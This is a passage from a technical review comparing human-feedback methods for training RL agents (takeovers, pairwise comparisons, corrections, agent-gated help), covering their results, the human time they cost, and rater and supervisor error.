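| Target tolerance instead of the person's rating | 706 | 0.58 |
| No noisy expert loss | 381 | 0.99 |

The fourth version replaced the supervisor's rating with a target tolerance, which was given to the supervisor before each drive and rose as the agent improved. The software used this target even if the supervisor reacted much earlier or later. Results got worse but were still much better than those of the other methods, so the rating is valuable, but a rough estimate of lateness also works well. No version ignored lateness, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from ranking takeover segments above uneventful ones and how much from the condition on α.

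On the humanoid, a simulated human both took over and answered the comparisons. With 150 late takeovers, LfDI earned a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,739 for the comparison agent, 3,587 for the noisy expert, 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 2,433 for EIL. LfDI's lead over the comparison agent is much smaller than the variation in the results. Comparisons may have done relatively well there because a simulated human answers without mistakes.

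### A comparison agent that also had takeovers

The comparison agent imitated the same takeovers as HG-DAgger and also received comparisons, so these experiments don't test preference-based reinforcement learning against human-gated learning. The agent nearly tied with HG-DAgger on Highway, which means that 2,200 comparisons and the noisy expert loss added almost nothing to the takeovers there. This result doesn't show how far comparisons could replace takeovers. Zhu and colleagues also tried learning the cost from comparisons alone, which performed poorly. They suggest this may be because there were too few pairs.

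Too few pairs can't be the whole explanation, since Christiano and colleagues' robots learned to walk from 700. Those robots practised for many steps with reinforcement learning, and the raters kept seeing their latest behaviour. Here the comparisons covered existing recordings, and the policy minimised only the cost of its immediate action, with no value function to estimate later costs. It could learn not to move into a gap that closes two seconds later only if the cost model already assigned a high cost to the move itself. LfDI has the same limitation, but its rankings concentrate on the moments leading up to danger, which may have made the limitation less harmful.

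The choice of pairs may also have put comparisons at a disadvantage. Selecting segments by disagreement has often worked little better than selecting them at random, and here the disagreement was between cloned policies, not reward models.

The study also didn't match the methods on human time. At four seconds each, 2,200 comparisons would take almost two and a half hours, on top of the watching and steering needed for the takeovers. LfDI needed the same watching and steering plus 2,200 ratings, which were probably quicker because the person had just been driving. Zhu and colleagues don't report the human time for either method or the number of people who took part. They also don't report how many crashes occurred while the agents trained, so the termination rates cover only safety after deployment.

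### Six kinds of feedback from a simulated human

LfDI's gain came from the timing of takeovers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared corrections that contain no timing information with five other types of feedback. All the feedback was simulated, either from the environment's true reward or from trained expert policies.

| Feedback | What the simulated human provides |
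|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment |
| Comparison | The better of two segments |
| Demonstration | An expert segment, ranked above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert segment from the same starting state, ranked above the agent's |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Unlike a takeover, a correction begins only after the agent's segment has run to its end, including any crash. The expert then starts again from the state where the segment began. This means nobody prevents any harm, and the data don't show when a person would have stepped in. The software keeps the correction only if it received a higher total reward than the original segment.

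For each type of feedback, Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 examples, mostly about segments of up to 50 steps, and then trained an agent on that model with ordinary reinforcement learning. They used ten environments, including six with simulated bodies, a robot-arm task and three driving tasks from highway-env, and collected five separate sets of feedback for each. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' agents, these agents maximised long-term reward. But each reward model was fixed before the agent started training, so nobody could correct the mistakes the agent found in it.

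Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best agents, though demonstrations were best for Swimmer, a jointed body that moves through water. Feedback types other than comparisons matched or beat them across the environments, which challenges the common assumption that comparisons are the best input. In three environments, some feedback types produced agents as good as the experts. On Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, learned rewards were much worse than the true reward.

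The feedback types that performed best are the hardest to get from people. A description assigns a number to the average of many states and actions. For a simulated body, that average is a list of joint angles, speeds and forces that few people could interpret. Between corrections and comparisons, the two types most relevant here, the evidence slightly favours comparisons. In preliminary trials on the HalfCheetah running task, corrections were the weakest of five types. Averaging the rewards from any two of the other types worked better than using either alone.

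Comparisons also held up relatively well with less feedback, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. Metz and colleagues caution that the way they reduced the data may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions. Noise had less predictable effects. It reduced the accuracy of reward models trained on ratings and comparisons more than those trained on descriptions, but moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly flips the verdict on nearly equal segments, which keeps the model from giving tiny differences too much weight. STAR softens verdicts for a similar purpose.

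The accuracy of a reward model poorly predicted how well the agent trained on it would perform. On Ant, the learned rewards tracked the true reward closely, but the agents were mediocre. On the humanoid, they tracked it less closely, but the agents performed almost as well as the expert. A reward that differs from the true one can still lead to good behaviour, so measuring only how well a model predicts people's judgements can't show how well an agent would learn from it.

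Averaging the reward models for all six feedback types worked as well as the best single type on HalfCheetah, but no better than the average type on the two-legged Walker2d. Combining feedback types therefore does not always improve performance, even when all the feedback comes from a simulated expert.

Giving the same number of answers takes much more work for some types of feedback than for others. Ten thousand corrections of 50 steps require 500,000 steps of expert control, more than 30 times as many as any of PVP's supervisors steered in MetaDrive. The simulation also applied noise on a comparable scale to every type. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), who built the *RLHF-Blender* interface for collecting such feedback from real people, expect its quality to depend on the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training, and the person's knowledge and effort. If people find it harder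 to correct a segment than to choose between two, a simulation with comparable noise for both makes corrections look better than they would be in practice.

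## Human time, attention and error

A correction takes more work than a choice between two clips, so the number of answers doesn't show which approach takes more human effort. Time is a better measure, and many of the studies above report enough to estimate it. Christiano and colleagues equate 5,000 comparisons with about five hours of labour, or 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, the 900 comparisons for the Hopper's backflip would take 54 minutes, which agrees with their report of less than an hour. For takeovers, human time is the length of the session, since the person watches whenever they aren't steering. The table splits each session into steering and watching according to the share of steps under human control.

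| Method and task | Answering or steering (minutes) | Only watching (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robotics task, 700 comparisons | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari game, 5,500 comparisons | 330 | 0 | 330 |
| Saunders and colleagues, blocking in an Atari game | Not separated | Not separated | 270 |
| ReQueST, apple arena, recordings and sketches | 10,200 | 0 | 10,200 |
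| HACO, MetaDrive | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| PVP, MetaDrive with a gamepad | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| PVP, Grand Theft Auto V | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| PPL, MetaDrive | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| HIL-SERL, seven robot-arm tasks | Not reported | Not reported | 60 to 150 each |

The rows can't be ranked because the tasks and the resulting agents differ. PPL used 12 minutes of human time to train a car that reached its destination on 76% of test drives, while PVP used 65 minutes to train one that did so on 92%. The table also leaves out preparation time, such as practice drives by PVP's supervisors.

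### What "human data usage" leaves out

Takeover studies rarely report the data in the last column. Peng and colleagues report "human data usage", the number of steps under human control, and say it shows how much effort people make. In Grand Theft Auto V, the human was in control for about one minute of a 16-minute session.

Counting only the time a person spends steering understates their total time by a factor of 1/ψ, where ψ is the share of the session they steer. The factor is about 17 for PVP in Grand Theft Auto V and 3.4 for PPL in MetaDrive. It grows as the agent improves, because the person steers less but keeps watching, so the count understates human time most for the best methods.

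Counting only the steps that supervisors steer can make a method seem to save human time when it doesn't. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, PPL's supervisors steered less than half as much as HACO's, but both had to watch for all 10,000 steps. The count is more accurate for agent-gated methods, whose supervisors can look away until the agent calls for help.

### An hour of labelling against an hour of watching

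Suppose a comparison takes c seconds and the simulator runs f steps per second. Then N comparisons take as long as watching M steps when

$$M=f\,c\,N$$

With c = 3.6 and f = 10, one comparison takes as much time as watching 36 steps. In an hour, a person can make 1,000 comparisons or watch 36,000 steps. HACO's 50 minutes would be enough time for about 830 comparisons, and PPL's 12 minutes would be enough for 200. A preference-based method would therefore take less human time than HACO in MetaDrive if it could match HACO's driver with fewer than about 830 comparisons. The MetaDrive experiments described above don't include such a method, so whether one could do this is unknown.

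The break-even point depends on the speed of the environment. On a real robot that takes five steps per second, a comparison is worth 18 steps, half the earlier figure. The break-even point also depends on how tiring watching is relative to labelling. If a minute of watching is as tiring as two minutes of labelling, HACO's session is worth about 1,670 comparisons. The workload surveys don't measure that ratio, since they compare takeover methods with one another.

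Long training runs favour comparisons over human gating. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps already taken, so each doubling of the run adds roughly the same number of comparisons. Under a human gate, doubling the run doubles the time someone spends watching. Takeover methods stay competitive because they need so few steps, but that advantage would shrink on a task that takes millions of steps even with good corrections.

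### What each job asks of a person

Raters comparing clips can take breaks, and they can return to a doubtful clip the next day because it is recorded. Five people can share 5,500 comparisons and finish in a little over an hour each. Raters also don't need to be able to do the task themselves. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP doesn't work where people can't demonstrate the task. They give the six-legged Ant robot, which needs an exact torque at every joint, as an example of something comparisons can still teach.

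Labellers can pause only within limits, because the agent keeps training in the meantime. Progress was irregular in one of Christiano and colleagues' Hopper runs after a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Dividing the labelling among several people also introduces disagreement between them.

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so an hour of labelling yields at most about 1,000 bits, and fewer when the answers are predictable. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık's overview of his own group's research, describes this limit as the main drawback of comparisons, along with having to watch several recordings before answering. His group found that spoken-style corrections, such as asking for larger slices, were almost twice as fast in clock time because the person watches only one recording and chooses what to comment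 on.

Shortening clips saves raters' time only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues noticed that raters needed a while just to understand what a very short clip showed, and that the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip only beyond a certain length. They chose the shortest clips above that length.

A takeover provides more information than a preference label but demands more of the supervisor, who has to notice the car drifting, decide to intervene, take the controls and steer well, all before the car hits something. The ethics rules of the PVP study limited each experiment to an hour and required at least three hours of rest afterwards, so one person could supervise for two hours in an eight-hour day. The limit was a precaution, not a measurement of human attention, but it suggests how much supervision the researchers thought reasonable to ask for.

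### Late and missed takeovers

In the GAINS experiment, when operators marked the same video repeatedly, their times often differed by more than a third of a second, and sometimes by more than 3.3 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 4.6 metres in a third of a second and 46 metres in 3.3 seconds. Operators' timing is probably worse in live supervision, because every video in the experiment contained a failure and the operators could wait for it. Late takeovers also produce worse training data, as Zhu and colleagues found with their simulated humanoid.

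A missed takeover is harder to study because nothing marks it in the data. People tend to get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and successful training makes bad actions rarer. The rate at which bad actions get through is the chance that the agent proposes one at a given step multiplied by the chance that the person misses it. Suppose that early in training the agent proposes a bad action at 5% of steps and an alert supervisor misses 2% of those actions, so one step in 1,000 goes wrong. If the agent later improves tenfold, to 0.5%, but the supervisor is now bored and misses 20% of the bad actions, the rate is still one in 1,000.

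These figures are invented, and the case for human gates depends heavily on how fast q rises in practice. Peng and colleagues assume constant attention, and their survey measured stress, not whether people's reactions slowed. A useful test would be to insert known faults into the agent's driving at random times and compare how many the supervisor caught in the first and last ten minutes.

### One method, two scores

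PVP's success rate in MetaDrive depended on who supervised it. It was 46% after 10,000 steps with Cai and colleagues' supervisors, but 17% after 20,000 steps with Xue and colleagues' supervisors.

Several differences could explain the gap:

- Cai and colleagues' supervisors had practised, while Xue and colleagues' were novices.
- Only the novices had to cope with delayed controls and a simulation that sometimes sped up.
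- Cai and colleagues' supervisors could use a gamepad, while the novices had a keyboard.
- Cai and colleagues used the same ten-step window for all interactive methods. If PVP's supervisors also saw the preview of the car's path, they could react earlier.
- Each group ran PVP for comparison with a method of its own, and may have tuned it or set up the traffic differently.

The keyboard probably explains little, because PVP did nearly as well with a keyboard as with a gamepad in its developers' study. Delay seems a likelier cause, because PVP treats whatever the person does in the current state as correct. If a key press arrives half a second late, the software pairs a correction meant for the start of a bend with a position five steps further on, and trains the agent to make the correction there.

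The published numbers are not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributes to the gap. That would take an experiment using one version of the code and four groups of supervisors (novice and practised, each with and without the delay). Until someone runs that experiment, a PVP score reflects the supervisors as much as the algorithm, and the same caution applies to other methods that copy human actions.

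Raters also vary, and their mistakes are easier to count in a task with a known reward. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had ten people who work with reinforcement learning compare clips of the Hopper. Judged by the true reward, 12.8% of their ordinary pairwise answers were wrong. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would make only 5% of answers wrong, since a random answer is right half the time. Pairs of clips of similar quality may account for the remaining errors.

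### Getting more from a rater's time

Kompatscher and colleagues studied whether a rater could judge many clips at once. Their software sorts the agent's recent behaviour into a tree of similar movements and displays the tree as a wheel. The rater picks two groups, removes any clip that doesn't belong, and says which group is better. For groups of eight and five clips, the software stores eight comparisons, so that every clip appears at least once. Storing all 40 possible pairs often left the agent stuck with mediocre behaviour.

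The software also suggests groups, using the disagreement between several copies of the reward model:

$$s=\frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\,v_{\text{within}}+\epsilon}$$

Here v_between is the average disagreement over pairs drawn from different groups, v_within is the average over pairs from the same group, r is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If v_between is 0.6 and v_within is 0.2, two equal groups score 3, while groups of eight and four score 1.5. The rule favours a question whose answer is uncertain and applies to everything in each group.

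Each of the ten participants spent 21 minutes with the new interface and 21 with ordinary pairs. With the new interface, they produced 86.7% more comparisons, and the error rate fell from 12.8% to 10.8%. Hoppers trained with the new interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with ordinary pairs, but with ten participants the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the new interface harder to use, and one of the most successful called it more cognitively demanding.

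The gain in comparisons overstates the gain in information, because eight comparisons from one verdict are not eight separate judgements. When the researchers tested the schemes with a simulated human and gave each the same number of comparisons, groups chosen by the formula did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated human did better than the formula's, but their advantage over ordinary pairs was not statistically significant. The simulated human chose groups by their true average reward, which a real person can only estimate by eye. The benefit therefore seems to come partly from the number of comparisons and partly from letting a knowledgeable person choose the question.

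The researchers used the interface to teach three new movements with 601, 616 and 1,032 comparisons, taking 34 to 40 minutes each. They spent 3.5, 3.9 and 2.0 seconds per comparison, and the first two times are no faster than the contractors' in 2017.

Another way to save time is to make people's answers match the model used to interpret them. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that people judge a segment by adding up its rewards. They may instead judge how good the decisions were, which researchers measure by regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal five moves away. In one segment it makes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, and in the other it makes two moves towards the goal. The first segment has the higher total reward, -1 compared with -2, but the second has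 lower regret.

| Segment | Reward within the segment | Best total from the start | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, with a coin | −1 | 42 | 3 |
| Towards the goal | −2 | 45 | 0 |

Someone who adds up rewards would choose the coin with probability 0.73, while someone who judges by regret would choose it with probability 0.05. If software designed for the first kind of person is given answers from the second, along with the correct penalty for a move, it will assign coins a negative value.

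In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people answer without changing what they want. Showing people the calculated reward or regret brought their answers close to the intended preference model. This method requires already knowing the reward, so the result only shows that the idea can work. Training people to apply a particular preference model also worked well. Rewording the question takes much less effort, but its effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

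Training raters takes effort, and it may not carry over to new tasks. When people in a follow-up had to apply what they had learned to a new task, their answers no longer followed one of the models at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the exercise was too tiring. A developer who has to retrain raters for every task would lose some of the advantage of using people without special skills.

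### One person and many agents

In the takeover experiments with people, one person generally supervises one agent. The supervisor has to watch every agent constantly, so a person supervising two will sometimes be watching one when the other needs intervention. Labelling scales more easily because software can collect clips from any number of agents into one queue.

Agent gating loosens that limit except when two or more agents ask for help at once. If each of five agents independently needs help 10% of the time, at least two need it at the same time about 8% of the time. With ten agents, the figure is 26%. A robot arm can usually stop its motors and wait, but a car in traffic can't, so its supervisor needs enough spare time to make overlapping requests very rare.

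In Lin and colleagues' UniIntervene++, software supplies most of the help. Its scheduler chooses between the agent, a demonstrated path and a task program. It applies a small penalty for each use of help and for long stretches of control, to discourage unnecessary help. At intervals, the software makes the agent work alone. These unassisted stretches get longer if the arm keeps up with the demonstration and stays near its path several times in a row. On the ring task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

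A person controlled the arm for about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training on the ring task. If HIL-SERL trained for as long, as the matched budgets suggest, its operator steered for 51 minutes. But the published rate counts only the steps the person controlled, and the person is also there as a safety override. If someone had to stand by the arm throughout, the human time was still over two hours. The figures also leave out the work of writing the task program. In tests on two tasks, choosing among the three options at random, with fixed odds, gave success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler, so most of the benefit comes from the quality of the help rather than its timing.

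A learned gate also responds only to what its designers measure. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an earlier automated system closed the gripper on empty air, returned to the demonstrated path and carried on without the ring. Anyone watching would have seen the mistake. UniIntervene++ recovered because its task program could reopen the gripper and try again. But it tests the agent's competence by tracking the position of the arm's tip, so an arm that moves correctly with nothing in its grip could pass.

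A learned gate also removes the information in a person's decision not to intervene. PVP and EIL treat an uncorrected step as acceptable because a person saw it and let it go. When software decides whom to call and when, an uncorrected step may be one that nobody saw, so these methods can't simply replace the human gate with a learned one and keep their assumptions. The person who stays on as a backstop has the dullest version of the job, waiting beside a robot for two hours to step in for a few seconds.
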